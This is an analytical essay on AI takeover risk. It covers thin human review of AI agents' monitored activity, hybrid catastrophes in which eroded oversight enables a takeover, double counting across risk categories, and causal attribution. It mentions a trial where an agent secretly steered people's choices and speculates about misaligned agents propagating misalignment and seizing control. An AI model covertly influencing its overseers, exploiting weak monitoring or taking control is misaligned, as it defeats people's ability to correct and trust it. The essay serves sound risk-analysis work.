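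People review very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI publication that the company's monitoring escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them, according to the company's August 2026 risk report and the Anthropic Institute. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand records, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, and people read roughly one in every one to two million. This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

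The companies have a strong incentive to reduce human involvement further. Anthropic reported that Claude's work sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the waiting disappeared and nothing else changed, a session would finish in a fifth of the time. As AI speeds up the other steps, the remaining human steps cause a larger share of the delay.

Decision-making is the least delegated component. People still set the main research directions and decide whether to train or release a model. Anthropic reports that Claude doesn't run any measured part of its research fully autonomously. But formal approval may be a weak check. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agent influenced them, since they might have chosen many of those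 options anyway.

These figures support the first step in the standard hybrid case, in which delegation weakens human oversight, but with two qualifications. The review rates are snapshots, and a rate can fall because agents are doing more, even if people review as many records as before. A low rate also doesn't show how many problems get through. That depends on how well the AI monitors pick out the serious cases, so 50 human reviews a week might be plenty with good monitors, while 50,000 might be too few with poor ones.

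Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this problem by planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports already do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. Outside testers have tried this method on AI monitors at both companies, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

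Oversight needs to be fast as well as accurate. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

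The evidence doesn't show that weaker oversight would allow a takeover to succeed. Showing this would require evidence that an AI system would attempt a takeover, that the human review of earlier years would have stopped it, and that today's mixture of human and AI review would not. Pistillo and colleagues argue that misaligned agents could make their successors misaligned too, and that people would be less able to notice. The argument is plausible, but none of the review figures test it. The figures also cover only AI companies, whereas Christiano's catastrophe involves the police, the army and much of the economy.

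### Time to repair the safeguards

Takeover risk does not necessarily rise as oversight erodes, because slow deployment also gives people warnings and time to act on them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about gradual problems in general. People have years to study a slow loss of influence as it happens, possibly with AI's help. By the time a takeover is obvious, however, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be resisting.

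In the earlier example, suppose ten years of delegation raise an attempted takeover's chance of success from 20% to 60%. During those years, developers learn from small incidents how misaligned systems behave, and better training cuts the chance of an attempt from 10% to 3%. The chance of takeover is then 1.8%, slightly less than the original 2%, even though oversight is much weaker.

Delegating checks to AI may not weaken oversight. The OpenAI monitor caught the agent within 15 minutes, and no human staff could read millions of records a week. People who can still shut a system down may have more practical control if an AI monitor reliably alerts them than if they read a random sample of records themselves. But they lose a check that doesn't depend on AI, which matters if the monitor and the agents share blind spots.

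Safety engineering offers ways to catch the decline early. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies methods from accident research to AI and notes that a control system can become inadequate long before anything fails. Regular audits can reveal weaknesses, and formal reviews of each proposed change can prevent new ones. An organisation's failure to do either is also a warning sign. In the grid example, an annual drill in which engineers ran the network by hand would have shown the companies that this skill was declining while they still employed people who could teach it.

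Some governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. In July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which according to Pistillo and colleagues would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. The social conflict Jedlička describes could also push governments to restore safeguards, or it could be the shock that a weakened system can't survive.

But warnings may not arrive in time. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger but disagree about its size, so they might not pay for an expensive solution until something goes clearly wrong. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where each loss of human control may be too subtle to notice until people have given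 up their authority. It suggests tracking human influence over long periods, as medical researchers do with patients, but adds that researchers first need to define clearly what they are tracking.

The case for repair also assumes that oversight erodes more slowly than it can be repaired. That may be true of courts and ministries, which change over decades. It looks doubtful at AI companies, which, according to Pistillo and colleagues, expect to finish handing off their own research in 2027 or 2028.

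## How each scheme counts a hybrid outcome

Nobody knows yet whether people will repair their oversight of AI faster than it erodes. An estimate of total risk therefore has to cover both futures where oversight holds and futures where it fails, and a takeover could happen in either. A simple numerical example shows how the usual categories count cases where oversight fails and a takeover also happens.

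### An invented example

The figures in this example are fictional. Suppose there is a 40% chance that oversight erodes badly over the next few decades. AI systems have a 20% chance of taking over if it erodes and a 5% chance if it holds. If oversight erodes but no takeover occurs, there is a 12.5% chance that the erosion still leads gradually to permanent human disempowerment.

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
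|---|---|---|
| Oversight holds, but AI takes over | 60% × 5% | 3% |
| Oversight erodes, then AI takes over (the hybrid) | 40% × 20% | 8% |
| Oversight erodes and people lose their influence for good without a takeover | 40% × 80% × 12.5% | 4% |
| Oversight erodes, but people avoid catastrophe | 40% × 80% × 87.5% | 28% |
| Oversight holds and nobody takes over | 60% × 95% | 57% |

The three catastrophes add up to 15%. For simplicity, the example assumes that every takeover is permanent and that, in the hybrid futures, people could still have restored their oversight until the day of the takeover. It also treats every takeover after erosion as a hybrid, although some might have succeeded even against intact oversight.

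Safety engineers would call this table an event tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Engineers developed it for accidents such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor. An analyst starts with an initiating event, follows each success or failure of the safety systems along its own branch, and gives every branch a probability. Each future follows only one path through the tree, so adding up the paths counts each future once. Counting problems arise when people group the paths under headings.

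### Counting the hybrid twice

Suppose one research group studies AI takeovers and another studies the erosion of oversight. The takeover group reports an 11% chance of a catastrophe that ends in takeover, with 3% for takeover without erosion and 8% for hybrids. The erosion group reports a 12% chance of a catastrophe that involves erosion, which includes the same 8% for hybrids and 4% for erosion without takeover. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 23% instead of the true total of 15%, because both include the hybrids.

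The addition rule fixes this by subtracting the overlap: 11% + 12% − 8% = 15%. But the journalist can't apply it, because neither group has published the 8%. Multiplying 11% by 12% gives an overlap of only 1.3%, and so a total of almost 22%. That total is too high because multiplying assumes the two outcomes are independent, and in this example erosion makes a takeover four times as likely. From the published figures alone, the journalist can say only that the total is between 12% and 23%.

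Engineers meet the same difficulty in fault trees. Unlike an event tree, a fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A combination that includes no unnecessary failures is called a "minimal cut set". Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that these sets are usually not independent, because one basic failure can belong to several of them. Erosion is one such failure, since it can combine with an attempted takeover to produce the hybrid catastrophe, or with people's failure to recover their influence to produce the slow one.

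Engineers sometimes add the combinations' probabilities anyway. According to PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, part of a software manual, this is acceptable only when each combination has a very low probability. The sum is then only slightly too high, because two very rare combinations hardly ever occur together.

The journalist couldn't use this excuse even if AI catastrophes were far rarer. If the three catastrophic probabilities were each 1,000 times smaller, the true total would be 0.015%, but the two groups' figures would add up to 0.023%, which is too high by the same proportion as before. The overlap shrinks in proportion to the total because "ends in takeover" and "involves erosion" both describe the same hybrid futures.

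Long lists of risks can also lead to double counting. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of potential and observed risks from AI, includes many overlapping entries. Overlap is fine in a catalogue, where a missing entry does more harm than a repeated one, but it would be a serious problem if someone gave each entry a probability and added them up. Studying each entry alone wouldn't reveal the overlap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) criticises current methods for often analysing pathways to harm individually, which makes it hard to model how they combine.

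### Three ways to count it once

An analyst can avoid the double count by choosing a rule for the hybrid and applying it throughout.

| Rule | Categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by the final event | Takeover 11%, slow disempowerment 4% | 15% |
| Sort by whether erosion was involved | No erosion 3%, erosion 12% | 15% |
| Give hybrids their own category | Takeover alone 3%, hybrid 8%, erosion alone 4% | 15% |

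As with the house fires, each rule gives the right total but leaves a different impression. Sorting by the final event makes nearly three-quarters of the risk look sudden, while sorting by erosion makes four-fifths of it look slow. Two analysts who agree about every number in the example could still disagree about whether AI risk is mainly abrupt or mainly gradual, just because they sort hybrid outcomes differently.

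Sorting by the final event is the easiest rule to apply, since people can usually agree on whether a takeover happened. It suits emergency planners, who need to know how often to expect one. Sorting by erosion requires a judgement about how weak oversight must become before it counts as eroded. Lowering that threshold moves some catastrophes from the 3% category to the 12% category, even though nothing in the world has changed.

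A separate hybrid category needs the same threshold and also an estimate of the combined case, which is harder to think about than either half. But it lets readers work out the results of the other two rules by adding 8% to either 3% or 4%.

The journalist's mistake can happen even when each partition is sound, if people mix categories from different partitions. The takeover group could have taken its 11% from a valid table sorted by final event, and the erosion group its 12% from a valid table sorted by erosion. Adding the two figures would still give the mistaken total of 23%.

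Overlapping pathways can also be added without naming a hybrid category. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung briefly suggests putting the "destruction stories" in order and estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones haven't happened. In the example, takeover has a probability of 11%. Slow disempowerment has about a 4.5% chance in the remaining 89% of futures, so the total is 11% + (89% × 4.5%), or 15%. Starting with slow disempowerment instead gives 12%, then a 3.4% chance of takeover in the remaining 88%, and the same total.

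The order determines which story the hybrids are counted under, but it doesn't change the total. The analyst does have to multiply, because adding the 4.5% directly to the 11% gives 15.5%, a small error here that would grow if catastrophe were more likely.

### Leaving the hybrid out

Specialists often prefer unmixed cases. Someone who studies takeovers might count only those that succeed against working safeguards, so that erosion doesn't complicate the analysis. Someone who studies gradual disempowerment might exclude every future with a takeover, to show that the slow process is dangerous without one. Their figures of 3% and 4% add up to 7%, less than half of the true total, because neither specialist counts the hybrids.

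Adding the risks under Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses counts hybrids once or twice, depending on how one reads "decisive", and omits the slow disempowerment either way because it has no triggering event. Suppose a takeover can be the triggering event in an accumulative catastrophe, which makes accumulative risk 8%. If "decisive" covers only abrupt events that cause a catastrophe by themselves, decisive risk is 3%, and the sum of 11% counts the hybrids once. If it covers every abrupt takeover, decisive risk is 11%, and the sum of 19% counts them twice.

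These two mistakes have opposite effects on the total, so they can cancel out. If the hybrids had a probability of 4% instead of 8%, the broad reading would give 7% + 4% = 11%, which happens to be the correct total. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the categories are sound.

### Counting by end state

Suppose half of all takeovers, with or without earlier erosion, end in human extinction, and the other half leave survivors without lasting influence.

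| | Extinction | Disempowered survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover alone | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Hybrid | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Erosion alone | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 5.5% | 9.5% | 15% |

Sorting the catastrophes by end state gives totals of 5.5% and 9.5%. Hybrid futures are easy to classify this way because each ends in exactly one of the two states, so nobody has to decide how much erosion is enough. But the bottom row doesn't show the erosion, which was involved in 12 of the 15 percentage points.

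The double count returns if "disempowerment" includes extinction. It then covers all 15%, and adding extinction again gives 20.5%. Mixing the table's rows with its columns can also cause double counting. Adding "takeover" (11%) to "disempowered survivors" (9.5%) also gives 20.5%, because both figures include takeovers that people survive.

### Hearing about the slow pathway

The example also shows what should happen when someone who has worried only about takeovers learns that the erosion of oversight could be dangerous. Suppose two such people learn this on the same day and both accept every figure in the example.

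One of them had put the risk at 11%. She had always expected companies and governments to grow careless, so her estimate already included takeovers that succeed because oversight has weakened. The only new outcome for her is disempowerment without a takeover, so she adds 4 points for it and arrives at 15%.

The other forecaster had put the risk at 5%, assuming that AI systems would have to defeat safeguards that stayed in good working order. He now allows for the 40% of futures in which the safeguards have deteriorated and the chance of takeover is 20%, which raises his estimate of takeover from 5% to 11%. He then adds the same 4 points for slow disempowerment, so his total rises by 10 points and also reaches 15%.

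Adding the 12% for catastrophes that involve erosion to his old 5% would give him 17%, but it would count some takeover risk twice. His old estimate covered every future, including the 40% in which oversight erodes, and it already contained 2 points of takeover risk for those futures. The 8 points for the hybrid should replace those 2 points.

How much the news should change an estimate depends on what the estimate assumed. This is often unclear, because people tend to reach a figure by general impression and never write down whether they assumed the safeguards were working. Someone whose 15% covered everything that could go wrong with AI, slow or fast, may have no reason to change it.

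Learning about one overlooked pathway might also suggest that there are others. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that "state-space uncertainty" affects any estimate of the probability of doom. This is uncertainty about what the possibilities are, rather than how likely each one is. The invented example has no such uncertainty because its table lists every future. A real estimate would need some allowance for catastrophes that nobody has described yet, and there is no agreed way to decide how large it should be.

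### With and without a catastrophe

The two-branch formula of Sienicki and Sienicki separates existential outcomes with a civilisation-scale disaster from those without one. They write the disaster branch as a product, so that the full formula is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

E is an existential outcome and C is the disaster. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if the disaster happens, so 1 − Q is the probability that the disaster is existential.

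To apply the formula to the example, suppose that every takeover causes a disaster on this scale, and that another 9% of futures contain an equally large AI disaster from which people recover. Then P(C) is 20%. People avoid the worst in 9 of those 20 percentage points, so Q is 45%, and 20% × 55% gives 11%. Adding the 4% for slow disempowerment makes 15%, with the hybrid counted only in the disaster branch.

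The split between the branches depends on what counts as a disaster. A takeover could kill almost no one, for example if AI systems locked everyone out of the banks and ministries over a weekend and then kept shops stocked. If every takeover that leaves survivors is like this, the disaster branch falls to 5.5% and the other branch rises to 9.5%. The total stays at 15% as long as the analyst uses the same definition of C throughout the formula.

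The same cause can contribute to both branches, even though no future belongs to both. In the original version of the example, erosion was involved in 8 of the 11 points in the disaster branch and in all 4 points in the other. Similarly, when hospitals record one main cause for each death, deaths from lung cancer and heart disease are separate entries, but smoking makes both more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a disaster could also speed up disempowerment. Someone who learns that oversight is weaker than expected should therefore raise both terms of the formula.

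The disaster branch also includes outcomes that a disaster didn't cause. Suppose people permanently lose all influence in 2060, and in 2065 a huge AI-related blackout kills millions. This future belongs in the disaster branch because it contains both a disaster and an existential outcome, even though the blackout came too late to contribute to that loss. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that such a coincidence isn't enough to call an outcome catastrophe-mediated. Calling it that requires an explanation of how the disaster contributed.

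Q alone can mislead. Suppose better emergency planning removes 6 of the 9 percentage points of recoverable disasters and 1 of the 11 points of existential ones. The total probability of disaster is now 13%, and only 3 of those 13 points are recoverable, so Q drops from 45% to 23%. The remaining disasters look far deadlier, yet the planning has cut the disaster branch from 11% to 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the products.

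They also warn against calculating Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint. In the example, people avoid extinction in 72.5% of disasters. If extinction counts as a loss of influence, they keep their influence in 45%. Multiplying these gives 33%, but the right answer is 45%, because everyone who keeps their influence has also avoided extinction.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

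The formulas so far count ways for things to go wrong. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead count four ways for things to go right, which they call "survival stories", and calculate the probability that all four fail. Their time frame is a few thousand years.

| Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful |
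| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity |

Oversight has a narrower meaning here than in the invented example, since it concerns only systems that have destruction as a goal.

The model is based on the "Swiss cheese" account of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an accident normally happens only if the holes line up, so that every safeguard fails at once. Cappelen and colleagues multiply four probabilities: that the technical plateau fails, that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, that alignment fails given that both plateaus have, and that oversight fails given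 the other three failures. If each is 50%, the probability of humanity's destruction is 6.25%.

Small disagreements about the layers become large disagreements about the chance of destruction. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times the optimist's figure. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the two people's chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ by a factor of about three. They also conclude that even a person who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save humanity needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

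Survival stories can overlap. For example, humanity might ban extremely powerful AI without realising that it was scientifically impossible. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a castaway whom two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, the castaway can credit either company or both. But calculating the chance of rescue involves asking how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't, so it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. The model also works for hybrid catastrophes, which it can't count twice because it never adds pathways together.

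The formula needs conditional probabilities, and these are easy to get wrong. Suppose that society comes to depend heavily on AI in half of all futures. In that half, an attempt at a ban fails 80% of the time, and so does oversight. In the other half, each fails 20% of the time. Both fail in 64% of the dependent futures and 4% of the others, which averages 34%. A user who enters the average failure rate of 50% for each gets only 25%. With the technical plateau and alignment left at 50%, the chance of destruction is 8.5% instead of 6.25%. The formula gives the right answer if the user enters 50% for the failure of a ban and 68% for the failure of oversight after a ban has failed.

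Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. The more deeply people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder they will find it to resist further development. That reliance could also erode oversight.

One layer can damage another by working well. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody feels an urgent need to ban more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of these gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Grossi also argues that, if we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relations between the layers make destruction more probable than it first appears.

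Dung raises a different problem, that the list of stories may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. People could survive in such a world without a plateau, alignment or human oversight. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the chance that every story fails would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

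Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the risk, because omitting a way to survive makes the result too high. Adding up destruction stories gives a lower bound, because omitting a way to die makes the result too low. He recommends using both. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that their estimate is much too high. They reply that if you have listed all the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, it would be odd for the friend to miss it for some other reason.

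The upper bound holds only if humanity really does survive whenever one of the stories comes true, and this is what Vredenburgh disputes.

### Does a technical plateau remove accumulative risk?

The model counts a technical plateau as survival, regardless of its other layers. Vredenburgh objects that a plateau rules out only decisive risk, since reliance on many ordinary AI systems could still bring society down. If she is right, the model counts some catastrophes as survivals, and its estimate of the risk is too low.

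Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. They don't require it to be superintelligent, and they mention that millions of systems at a roughly human level could be dangerous too. In their reply, they consider fairly weak systems that lead to human extinction over hundreds of years. They say this future would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems turned out to be powerful enough to cause extinction. By this definition, even an AI system that today's engineers would find unremarkable is "extremely powerful" if enough copies of it, over enough time, can cause human extinction.

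This answer preserves the model but makes a technical plateau less likely, and people may not adjust their estimates to match. Cappelen and colleagues discuss reasons to expect a plateau, including doubts about whether larger language models will learn to plan and whether there is enough human data to train them. These are reasons to doubt that AI will match or surpass people, but they have little bearing on whether existing kinds of AI could slowly wear society down.

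Suppose a reader assigns 50% to the technical plateau because of such doubts, and 50% to each of the other layers. Suppose also that accumulated harms destroy humanity in a tenth of the futures with only weak AI. Those futures make up 5% of the total, so the real chance of destruction is 6.25% + 5%, or 11.25%. If the reader applies the definition correctly, the technical plateau fails in 55% of futures. But if the other layers stay at 50%, the calculated chance of destruction is only 6.9%.

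The other layers also need new numbers, because they were designed for a different kind of danger. Oversight in the model detects systems that have the goal of destroying humanity, and an accumulative catastrophe may involve no such system. Alignment in the model requires only that AI lack that goal, so many individually well-behaved systems could meet the requirement and still do great harm together. A ban is also less likely, because Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban, and a slow loss of resilience may produce no accident to learn from, as in Vredenburgh's banking example.

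Vredenburgh's objection is therefore wrong about the definitions but right about how people are likely to apply them. Dung makes the same point about his own example, saying that it doesn't help for a category to logically include a scenario if nobody thought of it when choosing the probability. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that they won't compare the ways AI might destroy humanity, and they name gradual economic disempowerment as one of them. Their model can include it, but their arguments about alignment and oversight are mostly about AI systems that come into conflict with people.

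The strict definition also makes a technical plateau hard to recognise. Cappelen and colleagues advise that on a strong technical plateau, safety research should turn to "less dramatic risks", such as misinformation and enfeeblement. This follows from the definition, because nothing on a true plateau can be existential. But a government that sees AI progress stall in 2040 would know only that AI had stopped improving. Enfeeblement might still destroy humanity over the next three centuries, in which case the stall would not have been a plateau under the strict definition.

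Even by its own definitions, the model leaves out some cases. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a race to develop AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds a powerful system. AI then never becomes extremely powerful, so the technical plateau has not failed, yet humanity may still be destroyed. One could count the war among causes other than AI, for which they suggest a separate adjustment, but the product of the four layers would then no longer include everything that AI development might bring about.

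The choice of end states affects the count as much as the choice of pathways. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a "mere loss of control", in which AI systems govern but people remain largely free in their personal lives. In the invented example, if all the disempowered survivors live like this, the total falls from 15% to 5.5%. It then excludes half of the hybrids and all of the slow disempowerment, whatever the probability of a technical plateau.

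Vredenburgh would extend the definition to include futures in which competition with AI for resources leaves people with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a reasonable use of the term, but they doubt that such futures are common, because competition strong enough to push people down to subsistence would probably push them below it, and they would die out.

In the same reply, they give an example of an accumulative extinction risk in which AI systems slowly gather power and then destroy humanity all at once. This would count as a takeover if it were classified by its final event.

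## Which cause a hybrid catastrophe is attributed to, and what would have prevented it

Classifying that catastrophe by its final event determines which category it counts toward but doesn't establish its cause. The AI systems gathered power for years and then attacked, and humanity might have survived if either the buildup or the attack had gone differently. Someone who asks for "the" cause may want to know whom to blame or which safety programme to fund, and these questions can have different answers.

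### Conditions and triggers

A background condition is already in place when something goes wrong, and a trigger is the last thing to change before it does. If a power surge burns down a house with neglected wiring, the wiring is the background condition and the surge is the trigger. In the standard hybrid case, weak oversight is the background condition and the AI systems' attempt to seize control is the trigger.

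People tend to notice triggers. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with a light switch. A light also needs a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change, though they remember the bulb's role when it burns out.

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie discusses a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie argues that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough to start the fire, although other sets could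 also have started one. He calls this an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

In symbols, the fire happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

A is the short-circuit, X is everything else in its set, and Y is every other way the house could catch fire. In the hybrid case, A could be weak oversight and X an attempted takeover that better oversight would have stopped. Y would then include a takeover by a system strong enough to defeat any oversight. A and X are interchangeable, so weak oversight and the attempt are both INUS conditions. Weak oversight resembles the missing sprinkler because each is the absence of something that would have stopped the trigger from causing the damage.

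Whether a factor counts as a cause or as part of the background depends on the question we ask. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he developed it now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure didn't. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the "causal field".

Investigators of a hybrid catastrophe would face the same choice. If they asked why a takeover succeeded in 2045 when a similar attempt had failed in 2035, they would blame the loss of oversight. They would blame the attempt itself if they asked why people lost control in June 2045 and not in May, when oversight was just as weak. Whoever wrote the inquiry's terms of reference could therefore determine its finding in advance by choosing which question it had to answer.

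A simpler test is to ask what would have happened without each factor. According to Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, if two events both happened and the second would not have happened without the first, then the first is a cause of the second. Both factors pass this test in the hybrid case. With good oversight the attempt would have failed, and without the attempt people would still have been in control the following week. (Lewis limits his analysis to events but accepts that other things can be causes, so it is a small step to apply his test to a condition like weak oversight.)

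The test doesn't rank the causes it finds. Lewis observes that people single out one cause as "the" cause because it is abnormal, because someone could have controlled it, or just because they want to talk about it. He calls these "principles of invidious discrimination" and says he has nothing to say about them.

### When another cause is waiting

The test becomes less reliable when a second cause would have produced the same effect. Mackie discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven. At 4:00 p.m., a man's condition guarantees that he will have a stroke at 4:55 and die at 5:00. At 4:50 he has an unrelated heart attack, which kills him at 5:00. The heart attack caused his death, even though he would have died at the same moment without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

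Mackie argues that the heart attack prevented the stroke, so only one complete set of conditions for the man's death was ever present. For Lewis, the death depended on some intermediate event, such as the heart stopping, which in turn depended on the heart attack, and no such chain runs from the stroke that never happened. Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory in response to doubts about how it handled pre-emption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

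The earlier laboratory example has the same structure. People were on course to lose all their influence by 2070, but a new system took over in 2050 and would have done so even under good oversight. The takeover caused the catastrophe, since people had not yet lost all their influence when it happened. Stopping the takeover alone would have delayed the catastrophe by only twenty years, and restoring oversight alone would not have delayed it at all, so people would have needed to do both to prevent it.

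A twenty-year delay would still be valuable, especially because someone might have used the time to reverse the erosion. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause accounts for delay by including anything without which a disease would have occurred later.

### Several causes for one case

Lewis's test is a way to answer "what if?". Epidemiologists also use a model to answer "why does it happen?", as *Unraveling Causality* puts it. Kenneth Rothman introduced this model to the field in 1976. A sufficient cause in the model is a complete set of conditions that makes a disease inevitable, and each condition is a component cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the idea to Mackie's INUS conditions.

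Rothman's original definition of a cause, which appears in Pearce and Vandenbroucke's *Educational note* (2020), covers anything that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events leading to an effect, so it includes both triggers and background conditions. Rothman and Greenland give the example of someone whose head injury permanently damages their balance and who, many years later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice and the lack of a handrail all caused the fracture. The lack of a handrail might have been the easiest of these to fix, although it was neither the first thing to go wrong nor the last.

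A case of disease can have several causes, so the shares of cases that epidemiologists attribute to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

(Cases per 100,000 people per year.)

Suppose smoking and drinking cause all the differences in the table. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some of the cancers needed both causes. Rothman and Greenland write that such a sum has "no upper limit". *The causal pie model* applies the same reasoning to the lights in a house, which need five things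 to shine, and gets "500% causality".

Some researchers object to totals above 100%, and Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes the question as debated. But insisting on 100% can lead to mistakes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases, leaving too few for workplace exposures to account for 40%. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause, though the 40% figure could still have been too high for other reasons. It would be easy to make the same mistake about AI. In the invented 15% example, takeovers occur in 73% of the catastrophes and erosion occurs in 80%, so erosion isn't limited to the 27% without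 a takeover.

We cannot divide a single case between its causes. Chickens with certain genes develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will see yellow legs in only one of them and call the condition genetic. A farmer who keeps only that breed but feeds it different kinds of corn will blame the diet. Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to assign part of the causation to the genes and the rest to the corn. Like the first farmer, a researcher who compared countries that all had weak oversight and differed only in their AI systems would see no effect of oversight on takeovers.

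### One entry for each death

Official death statistics follow a different rule. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables should list one underlying cause for each death. WHO defines this as the illness or injury that started the chain of events ending in the person's death. For an accident or an act of violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

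The underlying cause often comes before the last thing to go wrong. In a WHO example from *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, a patient has had pneumonia due to COVID-19 for ten days and, as a result, acute respiratory distress for two. The underlying cause is COVID-19.

Because each death has one entry, the categories add up to the number of people who died, and countries can compare their figures. Doctors still list the chain of events in the first part of the death certificate and other contributing conditions in the second. According to the *National Vital Statistics System* of the CDC, the US public health agency, statisticians in the United States code all of these conditions, and a computer program then selects one underlying cause. Researchers can therefore study combinations of causes as well as the official totals.

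Under this rule, erosion is the underlying cause of a hybrid catastrophe only if it started the chain of events. Coming first isn't enough. Erosion started the chain if AI systems attempted a takeover because people could no longer stop them. If they would have attempted it anyway, erosion only helped them succeed, which makes it more like a contributing condition.

Doctors face a similar problem when two conditions seem to have "added together" to cause a death. The CDC advises them to put the one that most directly caused it in the first part of the death certificate and the other in the second. That advice supports listing a takeover first if it would have been attempted anyway. So even under a strict rule of one entry per catastrophe, a hybrid could be counted as decisive or accumulative, depending on why the AI systems acted when they did.

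### What each measure would prevent

The preventable share is more useful for planning. It is the fraction of total risk that would disappear if people removed one contributing cause. We can calculate it from the 15% example if we make two assumptions. The first is that weak oversight itself raises the chance of a takeover from 5% to 20%, so restoring oversight would lower it again. If competition between companies caused both the weak oversight and the takeovers, restoring oversight might not help at all. The second is that a world spared a takeover would be as exposed to slow disempowerment as any other world with weak oversight.

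| Measure | Takeover | Slow disempowerment | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 4% | 15% | |
| Keep oversight intact | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10 points |
| Prevent all takeovers | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10 points |
| Do both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15 points |

If oversight never erodes, the lower 5% chance of takeover applies to every future, and nobody loses their influence slowly. If people instead prevent all takeovers, they remove 11 points of takeover risk, but the risk of slow disempowerment rises from 4% to 5%. It rises because eight of the 11 points were in futures with weak oversight, and in an eighth of the futures where those takeovers would have happened, people go on to lose their influence slowly.

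Each measure removes 10 of the 15 points, so each has a preventable share of 67%. The two shares add up to 133% because many of the hybrid catastrophes count towards both.

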